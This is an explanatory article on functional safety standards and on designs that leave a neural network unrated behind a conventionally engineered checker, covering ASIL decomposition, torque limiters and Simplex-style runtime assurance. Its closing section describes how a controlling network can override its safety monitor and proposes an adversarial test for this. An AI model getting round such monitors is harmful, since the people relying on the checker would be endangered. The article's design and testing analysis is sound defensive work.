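# Safety architectures that leave a neural network with a low or no integrity rating

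## Why would a designer leave a neural network without a safety rating?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with electronic and software systems whose failure can hurt people, such as brakes, flight controls and the shutdown systems of chemical plants. Engineers grade each safety requirement by the harm that would follow if the system did not meet it. The grade determines how rigorously they must specify, build and check the parts that implement the requirement. Some of these systems now use neural networks to perceive, plan and steer, but neural networks fit badly into the development process that a high grade requires. One response is to improve the network, and the evidence about it, until it qualifies for the high grade. Another is to put a small, conventionally engineered checker beside the network, give the checker the high grade, and leave the network with a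 low grade or none.

### Hazards, safety goals and integrity levels

Safety work starts with a list of hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Schildbach (2018) describes the automotive procedure in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, place each malfunction in the driving situations where it could do damage, and assess the risk of each resulting event. For every event they write at least one safety goal, usually to prevent the malfunction or lessen its effects. They grade each goal, and the requirements derived from it inherit that grade, down to individual pieces of software. A piece that serves several goals gets the highest of their grades.

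IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a tolerable failure rate. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) puts SIL 1 at roughly one failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 at one in 100 million. For functions that act only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard counts failures per use instead of per hour.

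ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A, the least stringent, to D. Three scores determine the level: severity (S0 to S3), how often the driving situation arises (exposure, E0 to E4), and how hard it is for an average driver to avert the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). According to Schildbach, a sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum, or a zero in any score, means QM ("quality management"), which calls for ordinary good engineering with no particular safety measures on top. According to a note in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, QM is not an ASIL, so a QM network in a car has no safety rating.

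Aviation safety guidance classifies failures by severity. The classes in FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current US guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, run from "no safety effect" through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. Software receives a matching assurance level from E up to A (the automotive letters run the opposite way). A catastrophic failure prevents continued safe flight and landing, and must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, translate this into about one failure in a billion flying hours.

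Lohn lines up the three schemes by approximate failure rate:

| Failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | | | Level A |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | ASIL D | |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | ASIL B and C | Level B |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | ASIL A | |
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | | Level C |
| 10⁻³ | | | Level D |

These figures are a rough guide to scale, and even rougher for software. Lohn cites the aviation software standard, DO-178C, for the point that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they can for the failure of a part. For software, a higher grade mostly means more review, more analysis and more complete tests.

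### What kind of fault a trained network shows

Hardware fails at random. For example, a logic gate gives a wrong value for one cycle or sticks at one value permanently. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, and a redundant part protects against it. Systematic faults are mistakes in a specification, a design or a piece of code. Every copy of the product contains them, and they appear whenever the triggering conditions recur, so adding a second copy of the same program doesn't help. Schildbach cites evidence that even versions written by independent teams are likely to contain the same errors. Engineers can remove a systematic fault only by changing the design or the process that produced it, which is why software standards emphasize process so heavily.

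A system with a functional insufficiency is dangerous even though nothing has broken and the software does what its developers intended, because the design cannot cope with the situation. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and leaves the safety of the intended behaviour to a companion standard, ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the specification ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in cars, keeps that division by extending ISO 26262 to deal with an AI system's malfunctions and ISO 21448 to deal with its insufficiencies.

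A neural network can fail because a memory error corrupts a weight, because the code that executes it has a bug, or because it runs exactly as trained and gives the wrong answer. Established methods exist for the first two, but the third is most of the problem. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces such errors to several causes. Training data has gaps, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A network can also learn accidental patterns in the data. One classifier for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background.

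A car's perception system can fail without any hardware fault, as it did when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, who was walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established a trajectory for her. The car also had a poor method of combining data from its sensors.

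Not everyone classifies such errors the same way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report built around IEC 61508, treats them largely as systematic failures and extends the list of countermeasures accordingly. The label matters less to a designer than the consequence that the whole fleet shares the error and a duplicate of the network repeats it.

### Why rated development fits networks badly

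Bloomfield and Rushby break the verification of critical software into three tasks. Engineers show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements, that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification, and that any part of the implementation that does not derive from a requirement, such as unused library code, can do no unacceptable harm. All three tasks assume a chain from requirement to specification to code that a reviewer can follow in both directions.

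Lohn uses automatic braking to compare conventional software with a learned component. In conventional software, a designer decides in advance how the car responds to each combination of radar reading and speed, and writes that decision as code. A colleague can read the code and test whether it matches the decision. With a learned component, the designer makes no such explicit decision, and the response takes shape in use, after testing and certification are over.

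The chain breaks at both ends. At the top, nobody knows how to specify in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a car, so in practice the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. The National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. At the bottom, none of the network's millions or billions of weights traces to a requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge recent progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but judge it some way short of the understanding that assurance needs. Testing alone cannot make up for this, because supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of failure-free running, or some 115,000 years for a single system.

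The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. They propose redesigning the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions they must operate in. This work is still at the research stage, and the standards are only starting to make room for its results. ISO/IEC observed in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbade it. The third edition of IEC 61508 will change this in part. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, it applies to AI software that developers can build and review under existing safety standards ("class I"). It applies to a second class only in combination with extra requirements from another document, and it excludes class III. The 61508 Association's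 *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. In aviation, *WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's AI working group, lists the planned machine learning standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

Manufacturers therefore have no established way to get a high integrity rating for a large perception or planning network. This is the practical reason to look for designs in which the network doesn't need one.

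### Assuring the checker instead

The alternative follows an old practice in safety engineering. Designers separate the parts that prevent or limit harm from the parts that deliver the ordinary function, keep the critical parts as small and simple as they can, and isolate them from the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers used very similar methods for bought-in software and software of uncertain origin, including unrated software in cars, well before anyone applied them to neural networks.

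The network proposes an action, and a short conventional program, the checker, tests it against an explicit safety rule. If the action passes, it goes to the brakes and steering. If not, the checker substitutes an action that engineers have verified beforehand. Engineers call the two parts the doer and the checker, and the standards have rules for dividing a rating between elements in this way. The checker gets the full development process, with traceable requirements, reviewed code and perhaps a mathematical proof, while the network gets ordinary quality control.

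If the checker is always right, the network's errors can make the car drive badly, but no safety goal depends on avoiding them. The car may hesitate, take the wrong exit, or brake repeatedly because the network proposes too many bad trajectories. This makes trips slower and less comfortable, and may drive customers away. ISO/IEC's classification puts AI of this kind in Usage Level D. Such AI is not part of a safety function, and segregation and control of its behaviour keep it from affecting one. The design also suits developers, who retrain networks often, because the evidence for the checker remains valid when the weights change, as long as the separation holds and the checker's assumptions still apply.

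The simplest cases are those where the checker needs very little information. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the aircraft, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, however strangely the AI flying it behaves. A car on a public road is much harder because its checker needs more information.

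### A car at 30 metres per second

For example, a driverless car might be travelling on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Several times a second, a learned planner proposes a trajectory, which is a path and a speed profile for the next few seconds. A checker compares the trajectory with the road ahead and can intervene only by braking. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop.

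One hazardous event here is that the planner drives the car into slower traffic ahead. The severity is S3 because the crash could be fatal, and the exposure is E4 because cars on motorways routinely follow other vehicles. With an attentive driver, an assessor might score controllability at C2, which gives a total of 9 and ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability is C3, and the total of 10 gives ASIL D. According to Schildbach, automation generally pushes safety goals towards the top of the scale because nobody is left to take over. In the architecture just described, the checker is rated ASIL D and the planner QM.

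ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk (reproduced in FAME's *Safe state*, 2025). For many conventional functions, switching off is enough. If cruise control detects a fault, it can disengage and the driver carries on. Schildbach observes that ISO 26262 was developed around functions of this type and tacitly assumes that a vehicle is safe once the faulty function is off. But if a driverless car switches off at 30 m/s, nobody is steering a vehicle that weighs well over a tonne. The car's safe state is standing still, off the carriageway, and something has to keep working until it gets there.

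Braking covers only part of that distance. The car must hold its lane during the 5 seconds of deceleration, and it then stops in a traffic lane with vehicles approaching from behind. A checker that can only brake therefore replaces a likely collision ahead with a smaller risk of being hit from behind. This is usually worthwhile when the danger ahead is real, but a false alarm exposes the car to the rear risk for no benefit.

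### Three conditions

Leaving the planner at QM is justified only if the checker covers every hazard the planner could cause. Suppose the planner proposes changing lanes into a car alongside. A checker that measures only the gap ahead would not detect the danger, and braking might not prevent the collision anyway. The unrated network is then the only protection against that hazard, so QM is the wrong rating for the network.

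The checker also needs an accurate model of its surroundings. If a stationary lorry is 60 metres away but the checker's input gives the distance as 90, even a flawless braking rule will approve a trajectory that hits the lorry. Bloomfield and Rushby regard getting an accurate model as the harder half of the problem. Conventional software can often check an action against a model of the surroundings, but in a car that model usually comes from learned perception, which can be wrong.

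Finally, the checker must not fail at the same time as the network. A shared power supply or processor could make both fail, and so could a scene that is difficult to interpret, even if their designs have nothing in common. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence of failure by observation, because it would require the same impossible amount of testing as the original claim. The designer has to argue for it based on how the two parts work and what they share.

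## How do safety standards let the rating move from one element to another?

The procedure in ISO 26262 is called ASIL decomposition. The designer replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, assigns each to a separate element, and may then develop one or both elements to a lower level than the original. The rules are in clause 5 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018). Decomposition is optional, but without it a network that steers a car inherits the full level of the steering hazard.

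### The procedure

The designer starts from one requirement with a level, say ASIL D, and writes two requirements that must each satisfy it alone. Schildbach describes the two as redundant towards their parent. Favaro and Piovesan's 2011 talk *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, given shortly before the first edition of the standard came out, adds that both elements must serve the same safety goal and lead to the same safe state. The two elements therefore cannot split the job between them, because the goal would then fail as soon as either element did, and the pair would be no safer than the weaker element.

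Next, the designer assigns the two requirements to sufficiently independent elements, meaning that no common cause disables both and a failure of one does not cause the other to fail. Clause 7 of Part 9 covers the analysis that has to show this independence. If the designer cannot show it, both requirements keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The project then has to build two ASIL D elements instead of one.

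Finally, the designer picks a pair of levels from a fixed list. No Magic, a maker of modelling software, gives the permitted pairs in its documentation:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter outside the brackets is the level to which engineers develop the element. The letter inside is the level of the original safety goal, and it stays the same after any further split. For example, two B(D) elements can each split into two A(D) elements, so four sufficiently independent ASIL A elements could together meet an ASIL D goal.

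If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, every permitted pair adds up to the original level. The list of pairs is a convention, although it looks like a result from probability theory. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, published two years before ISO 26262, criticized existing standards for presenting such concepts without any justification.

QM appears in the list only beside an element that keeps the full level. Two QM elements never together meet an ASIL, however different they are. A neural network can therefore be rated QM(D) only if another element satisfies the whole requirement at ASIL D.

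### What stays at the original level

Decomposition lowers the demands on the development process, which exists to prevent systematic faults, but it does not lower the targets for random hardware failures. Favaro and Piovesan list the belief that it lowers these targets among their ten common misconceptions. The safety consultant sakurai (2018), in *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, also reads the second edition as not lowering them, citing clause 5.4.5.

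In a discussion under the post, sakurai explains that a microcontroller rated QM(D) must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures, but has no remaining safety requirements for systematic failures, which include every software error. A team that puts a network at QM(D) therefore does not have to follow the ASIL D software process, but still has to account for random failures in the chip that runs the network. Another reader in the discussion cites clause 5.4.12, which requires engineers to integrate the two elements according to the original level, not the lowered ones.

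On Sakurai's reading, clause 5.4.7 of the standard gives the higher level to the safety mechanism when the other element is the intended function it guards. Practice was less settled in 2011. Favaro and Piovesan describe a project that considered C(D) for the main processor and A(D) for the guard, because the guard was an older part the project had to reuse and might have been too simple for more complex safety functions. This reversed arrangement would not help with a neural network, because it would put ASIL C on the element that is hardest to rate.

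These rules may change. ISO marked Part 9 for revision in July 2024, and ISO registered the project for a new edition that October.

### A torque limiter for lane keeping

Suppose a neural network uses camera images to set how hard the power steering turns the wheel to keep a car in its lane. The driver supervises with both hands on the wheel, but the steering motor is strong enough to wrench it away, which could be fatal at motorway speed. With severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C3, this event is rated ASIL D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) also includes some self-steering failures among its examples of ASIL D.

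Suppose also that tests show drivers can easily hold the wheel against 3 newton-metres of torque. The safety requirement, rated ASIL D, is then that lane keeping never applies more than 3 N·m. The designer splits this into two requirements. The first, rated QM(D), is that the network must never demand more than 3 N·m. The second, rated D(D), is that a separate limiter must cut the motor's power whenever the demand exceeds 3 N·m. The limiter sits between the network's processor and the motor. It needs no camera, map or information about the lane, because it only compares the demanded torque with the 3 N·m limit.

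If the network demands 8 N·m, the limiter cuts the power and the driver steers, which is the safe state. The limiter satisfies the requirement whatever causes the excessive demand, such as a corrupted weight, a bug or a misread image. If the limiter and the network are sufficiently independent, the network can stay at QM(D).

The same two parts make an invalid split if the safety requirement is a different one:

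| | Valid split | Invalid split |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement at ASIL D | Lane keeping never applies more than 3 N·m | Lane keeping never steers the car out of its lane |
| Network's share, QM(D) | Never demand more than 3 N·m | Steer towards the middle of the lane |
| Limiter's share, D(D) | Cut the power above 3 N·m | Cut the power above 3 N·m |
| Is the limiter enough by itself? | Yes | No, because 3 N·m in the wrong direction can take the car over the line |
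| Level the network needs | QM(D) | ASIL D |

In the second column, the designer has divided the work between the limiter and the network instead of duplicating the requirement. The limiter controls how hard the car steers, but only the network controls the direction, so the network inherits ASIL D.

The first column is valid only if a wrong torque below the limit is harmless. Such a torque is a separate hazardous event and needs its own scores. Severity and exposure are still S3 and E4. If the event is "simply controllable" (C1), the scores add up to 8 and the network needs ASIL B. The network stays at QM only if the event is "controllable in general" (C0), so the engineers have to set the limit low enough to justify a C0 rating.

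Whether a torque limiter can justify an unrated network depends heavily on the driver. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If a steering torque of 3 N·m produces a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the car reaches the lane line in about 1.3 seconds. A driver who is holding the wheel immediately feels the pull and resists it. In a driverless car nobody resists it, so controllability is C3 and the drift itself is an ASIL D event that the limiter cannot prevent. The limiter can therefore justify leaving the network unrated in a driver assistance feature but not in a robotaxi.

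### Where designers put the cut-off

Favaro and Piovesan worked through a split of this kind for a conventional function. A controller read several sensors and activated a motor, and activating it at the wrong moment was an ASIL D hazard. Each sensor could cause the hazard by itself, so each inherited ASIL D. The hazard analysis showed that wrong activation was dangerous only above a certain speed, so the engineers could use a simple guard that blocked activation above that speed.

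Adding the guard did not change any rating at first, because it ran as software on the same microprocessor as everything else. The engineers considered splitting the software into a QM part and a D(D) part, but the two would have shared an operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic unit, and proving their independence raised too many problems. They instead moved the guard to a separate programmable chip with its own clock and power supply and no operating system, which cost about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. The main processor then dropped to QM. They also rejected B(D) + B(D) as prohibitively expensive, since it would have needed two comparable processors and two differently designed sets of software.

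Cost therefore favoured D(D) + QM(D) even before neural networks were involved. A guard that only has to switch something off can be small, and a small ASIL D element can cost less than two medium-sized ASIL B ones. The arrangement is attractive as long as the safety rule is as simple as a speed threshold or a torque limit.

Some recent proposals put the redundancy inside the network instead. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) describe a network with a separate branch for each kind of sensor, such as camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). If one sensor fails, the other branches keep supplying information. The paper compares this to redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition. The design may well make the network more robust, but as a decomposition it would fail the independence requirement,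 because the branches feed one shared internal representation and the same later layers interpret it. An error in those layers affects every branch's contribution. Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying independence to future work.

### Unrated control systems in industrial plants

Chemical plants have long used unrated controllers alongside rated protection systems. An ordinary control system keeps a reactor's temperature steady, and a separate shutdown system stops the process if the reactor gets too hot. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004) says that the system performing a safety function may be separate from the equipment's control system. A control system that performs safety functions itself counts as safety-related and needs a rating.

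The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When somebody lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, an interlock must cut power to the motor and stop the blade within a second. This safety function must meet SIL 2. The rating applies to everything needed to perform the function, including the switch, the circuit and the brake, but it need not extend to a separate controller that sets the blade's speed in normal use.

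IEC 61508 attaches conditions to leaving that controller unrated. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...* reproduces the IEC's own summary of them from 2005, which refers to clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1:

- The designer must allow for a dangerous failure rate of the control system above 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- The designer must demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate allowed for.
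- The designer must determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the control system.
- The control system must be separate from, and independent of, all safety-related systems.

The first condition limits the credit that anyone can claim for an unrated system. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems* expresses the same limit as a minimum failure rate. The lowest rate anyone may claim for such a system is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 11 years of continuous operation. The designer of the shutdown system has to assume that demands on it will occur at least that often, however good the controller's record.

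ISO 26262 has no counterpart to the second condition for the software of a QM(D) element, at least according to Sakurai. The condition matters because the more often an element fails, the more reliable its protection system must be. Suppose the operator tolerates one accident in 100 million hours. If the controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the protection system may miss one demand in 1,000. If the controller is a neural network that fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, it may miss only one in 100,000. An unrated network therefore still needs a measured failure rate, because otherwise nobody can work out how reliable the protection system has to be.

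A measurement on this scale is at least feasible. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ takes a few hundred thousand hours of driving, which a few hundred cars can cover in about a year. The third condition is harder for a network to meet, because its errors depend on images that nobody has thought of yet. A designer can avoid this problem by listing failures at the output. Whatever happened inside the network, a steering command can be too strong, too weak, late, missing or in the wrong direction.

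### Monitored functions in aircraft

Aviation lowers the rating differently. RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), known as DO-178B, preceded today's DO-178C. Its section on safety monitoring allows the software level of a monitored function to fall to the level that goes with loss of that function. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that "failure" of an aircraft function covers malfunction and unintended function as well as loss. A monitor turns malfunction and unintended function into loss by switching the function off when it misbehaves.

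For example, an autopilot that pushes the nose down just before landing could destroy the aircraft, so its software is Level A. A suitable monitor can disconnect the autopilot when it malfunctions, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. If the safety assessment classes that disconnection as a minor failure condition, the autopilot can drop to Level D, one step above the lowest level, while the monitor takes Level A.

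RTCA attaches three conditions. The monitoring software must have the level that corresponds to the most severe failure condition of the function it monitors. An assessment of fault coverage must show that the monitor detects the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions. The failure that causes the hazard must not also disable the monitor or the protective mechanism.

Unlike the automotive list, the aviation rule sets a minimum rating for the network, which depends on what happens after the monitor switches the network off. With pilots on board, the minimum may be low. If nothing else can fly the aircraft, loss of the function is as catastrophic as a malfunction, and the monitor does not reduce the network's rating at all. The driverless car at 30 m/s is in the same position if its planner is the only thing that can steer. Its designer has to provide a fallback that keeps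 steering, and develop it to a high level, before the planner's rating can fall very far. ISO 26262 has a similar effect because it requires both elements to lead to the same safe state, but a designer who looks only at the table of permitted pairs could miss this.

### Documents written for AI

Two newer documents, both published in 2024, apply these ideas to AI. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 assigns Usage Level D to AI that sits outside the safety function and is subject to segregation and control of its behaviour. Segregation corresponds to the independence condition in the older standards, and the checker controls the behaviour. Technical reports give information and guidance but set no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim compliance with one as it can with ISO 26262. A follow-up, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements.

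ISO/PAS 8800 is the specification for AI in road vehicles. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it recommends following its guidelines whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, particularly when the risks can be traced to the model's behaviour. Developers derive the AI's safety requirements from several inputs, including the requirements that the vehicle's designers have allocated to it and the insufficiencies found in operation. A valid split should leave the AI with fewer safety requirements. In the lane-keeping example, excessive torque no longer depends on the network, so the network needs no AI safety requirement to prevent it. The network can still cause drift below the limit, and the specification's guidelines would still apply to that drift unless the engineers can show that drivers control it.

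### Can a QM network still cause harm?

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that a QM rating falsely reassures developers. They say developers often leave QM components out of rigorous safety analysis because they assume these components cannot contribute to a hazard. They consider this assumption wrong for AI-based perception, because a perception network can cause harm even when its hardware and software work as designed.

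Their worked example is a hands-off driving feature intended only for certain motorways. The driver may let go of the wheel but remains responsible throughout. A perception system decides whether the car is on a suitable road. In the scenario, the car is on a similar road near a motorway, and the system wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The feature then computes a wrong trajectory, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

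Under ISO 26262, the event is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, which means QM. In this analysis, the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. The event is also rated S2 and C2 under ISO 21448, which deals with functional insufficiencies. That standard calls for a closer look at the remaining risk whenever both scores are above zero, regardless of exposure. A team that stopped at the QM rating would not do the ISO 21448 analysis.

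Abbaspour and colleagues then assume that the remaining risk is too high and derive countermeasures. For instance, the car must check its location with at least three kinds of sensor, and the network may misjudge the road at most once in ten hours of continuous operation. These figures illustrate a method and do not come from a real product. One misjudgement in ten hours is 10,000 times as frequent as the 10⁻⁵ per hour in IEC 61508. Most misjudgements would do no harm, but the comparison suggests that a realistic perception target can be far looser than a traditional safety target. The National Academies raise the same concern about networks that detect whether a car is inside its intended operating conditions, because errors in the detector weaken the safety guarantee that depends on it.

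A defender of ISO 26262 can reply that the hazard analysis was wrong. Raising any one of the three scores by one point would give the event ASIL A, and there are grounds for raising the controllability score to C3. Abbaspour and colleagues observe that drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs, and a driver who trusts the car's offer and lets go of the wheel is badly placed to avert a collision. A component also takes the highest level of all the functions it serves. The paper describes low-level perception as an input to emergency braking and lane keeping as well, so the result for one feature does not determine the rating of the whole perception system.

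This reply is convincing about the scores, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Even if S2, E2 and C2 are all correct and the event is properly rated QM, people can still get hurt. ISO 26262 provides no further guidance at that point because it covers malfunctions and excludes nominal performance, so the second analysis is necessary even when the first contains no mistake.

The objection is weaker for a network that got its rating through decomposition. In the Qualcomm case, the hazard analysis produced a plain QM, and no checker monitors the network. A QM(D) rating means that the hazard is rated ASIL D and that another element prevents it. The torque limiter stops an 8 N·m demand just as well when the network has misread a shadow as when a memory cell has failed. If a QM(D) network causes the hazard through an insufficiency, the limiter was not enough by itself and the decomposition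 was invalid.

However, the protection covers only the hazard that the designer split. A car with both features could have a faultless torque limiter and still offer hands-off driving on the wrong road. If it then crashed, every steering command might have been below 3 N·m, so the limiter would have passed them all.

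## How does a doer/checker design work, and what must the checker carry?

The torque limiter compares one number with one limit, but a checker for a driverless car has to judge a whole trajectory, and something else has to drive the car when the checker rejects that trajectory. Engineers have built doer/checker pairs since the 1990s. Aerospace engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, which means supervising an unverified controller during operation and overriding it when necessary.

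### One control cycle

Take the car at 30 m/s again, with a learned planner that proposes a new trajectory ten times a second. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The planner reads the sensors and proposes a trajectory.
2. The checker compares the trajectory with an estimate of the surroundings, and tests whether the car could still stop safely after following it for one more cycle.
3. If so, the trajectory goes to the brakes and steering.
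4. If not, or if no trajectory arrives before the deadline, the fallback takes over. Here it brakes at 6 m/s² and holds the lane.

The checker must look one cycle ahead. Suppose a stationary lorry is 77 metres away and the planner proposes to hold the car's speed. The car needs 75 metres to stop, so it is safe at this moment. A tenth of a second later it has covered 3 metres, and the remaining 74 metres are too few to stop in. The checker therefore has to reject the proposal now, while braking can still stop the car 2 metres from the lorry. It can accept an action only if the action does no harm itself and leaves the fallback able to work afterwards.

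Some checkers alter a proposal instead of replacing it, for example by reducing the planned speed just enough to pass the test, but their logic is otherwise the same.

### Using simplicity to control complexity

The computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) made the case for this arrangement in *IEEE Software*. He examined how a program's reliability depends on its complexity and on the resources available to develop it. He used this analysis to question many engineers' belief in diversity, the idea that several different versions of a program voting on each output should be more robust than a single version.

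A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the budget matters. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, gives the usual reliability formula, in which the probability of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt) and λ is the failure rate. Suppose λ equals the program's complexity divided by the effort put into building and checking it. Suppose also that a team has 12 units of effort and t is 0.1.

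| How the team spends its effort | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| One program of complexity 10, with all 12 units | 92% |
| Three versions of that program, with 4 units each and a majority vote | 87% |
| A checker and fallback of complexity 1, with 6 units | 98% |

The three versions do worse than the single program because each gets too little attention, even though the calculation favors them by assuming that they fail independently. In the last row, the team still has 6 units for the complex program. That program will fail more often than in the first row, but the system's safety no longer depends on it.

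*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A team has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that somebody has proved correct. The fast program sorts the list first, and a checker confirms in one pass that the items are in order. If they are out of order, or if the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The sorting is usually fast, and the output is always correct whatever the unverified component is, even if it is a person sorting by hand.

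A program can recognise a correctly sorted list, but it may have no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, checks only whether the vehicle would remain in a condition that the simple controller can stabilize. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, even though some may be wrong. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

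Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated normal flight controller gives optimized control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years by then. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

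According to Sha, three properties of such a design need to be verified. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between them. The simple component must run on time, and it must keep working through all the faults the designers have allowed for. None of these properties depends on how good the complex component is, so the idea carries over to neural networks.

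### Doer/checker and commander/monitor

The slide deck *Autonomy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Topics and Challenges* presents doer/checker as Simplex for systems based on machine learning, and traces it to a 1996 technical report on Simplex. The main change is the reason for distrust, since Sha worried about leftover bugs in complex code, whereas a learned doer may propose something dangerous even if it contains no bugs.

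Commander/monitor pairs, which are common in aircraft, are similar to doer/checker designs. The commander computes a command and sends it to the actuator. The monitor often computes the same command separately and disconnects the commander if the two results differ by too much. This works well when the command comes from a formula that two teams can both program. For a neural network, recomputing the command would take a second neural network, and two good planners may change lanes at different times without either being unsafe. Designers therefore prefer a checker that tests a safety property and leaves the choice of action to the doer.

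The pattern has persisted through several generations of AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots.

### Properties that the checker leaves out

In the sorting example, a checker that tested only the order of the items would accept an empty list, since nothing in it is out of order. Sha prevents this by making the fast sorter work through a small verified program that lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. Without that program, somebody would have to verify that the sorter itself keeps the items intact.

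The same happens in a car. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, point out that a checker which covers only some of the safety properties implicitly trusts the doer with the others. To keep the doer unrated, the designer has to add each missing property to the checker, along with whatever the checker needs to enforce it:

| Property | What the checker needs |
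|---|---|
| Do not hit traffic ahead | Distance and closing speed ahead, and brakes |
| Do not change lanes into another car | Distances and speeds beside and behind the car, and a way to hold the lane |
| Do not run a red light | The state of the right traffic light, and the position of the stop line |

Everything in the right-hand column, along with the fallback, the switch and the deadline timer, needs the integrity level that the hazard requires. A checker that enforces the last property is likely to depend on a neural network, because systems usually use one to recognise traffic lights.

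### A doer that can overrule its checker

Kane and colleagues describe a common mistake, which they call command override. The designers believe only their safety layer matters for safety, but have left the driving software a way to override it.

In one version, the safety layer takes over only when the driving software's self-test reports a fault or the software stops sending a "heartbeat", a regular signal that it is still running. Both methods miss faults. A timer in the computer can keep producing the heartbeat after much of the driving software has crashed. Software can pass its self-test because it works as designed, even though the design is dangerous. In either case, the car follows an unsafe trajectory and the safety layer does not take over.

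Another version starts when designers try to reduce unnecessary refusals. The checker leaves a wide margin around obstacles to keep its calculations simple, so it stops the car from entering an alley only slightly wider than the car. The designers then let the driving software declare such an alley safe. If the software has misjudged the width, it will override the checker just when the check is needed. Kane and colleagues argue that designers must either accept the refusals or build a more discriminating checker and develop the extra complexity to the high integrity level.

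Their test for such mistakes is to assume that the doer deliberately tries to cause the worst possible harm, with complete knowledge of the design, and then ask, "Could it compromise safety?" If it could, the doer is safety-relevant.

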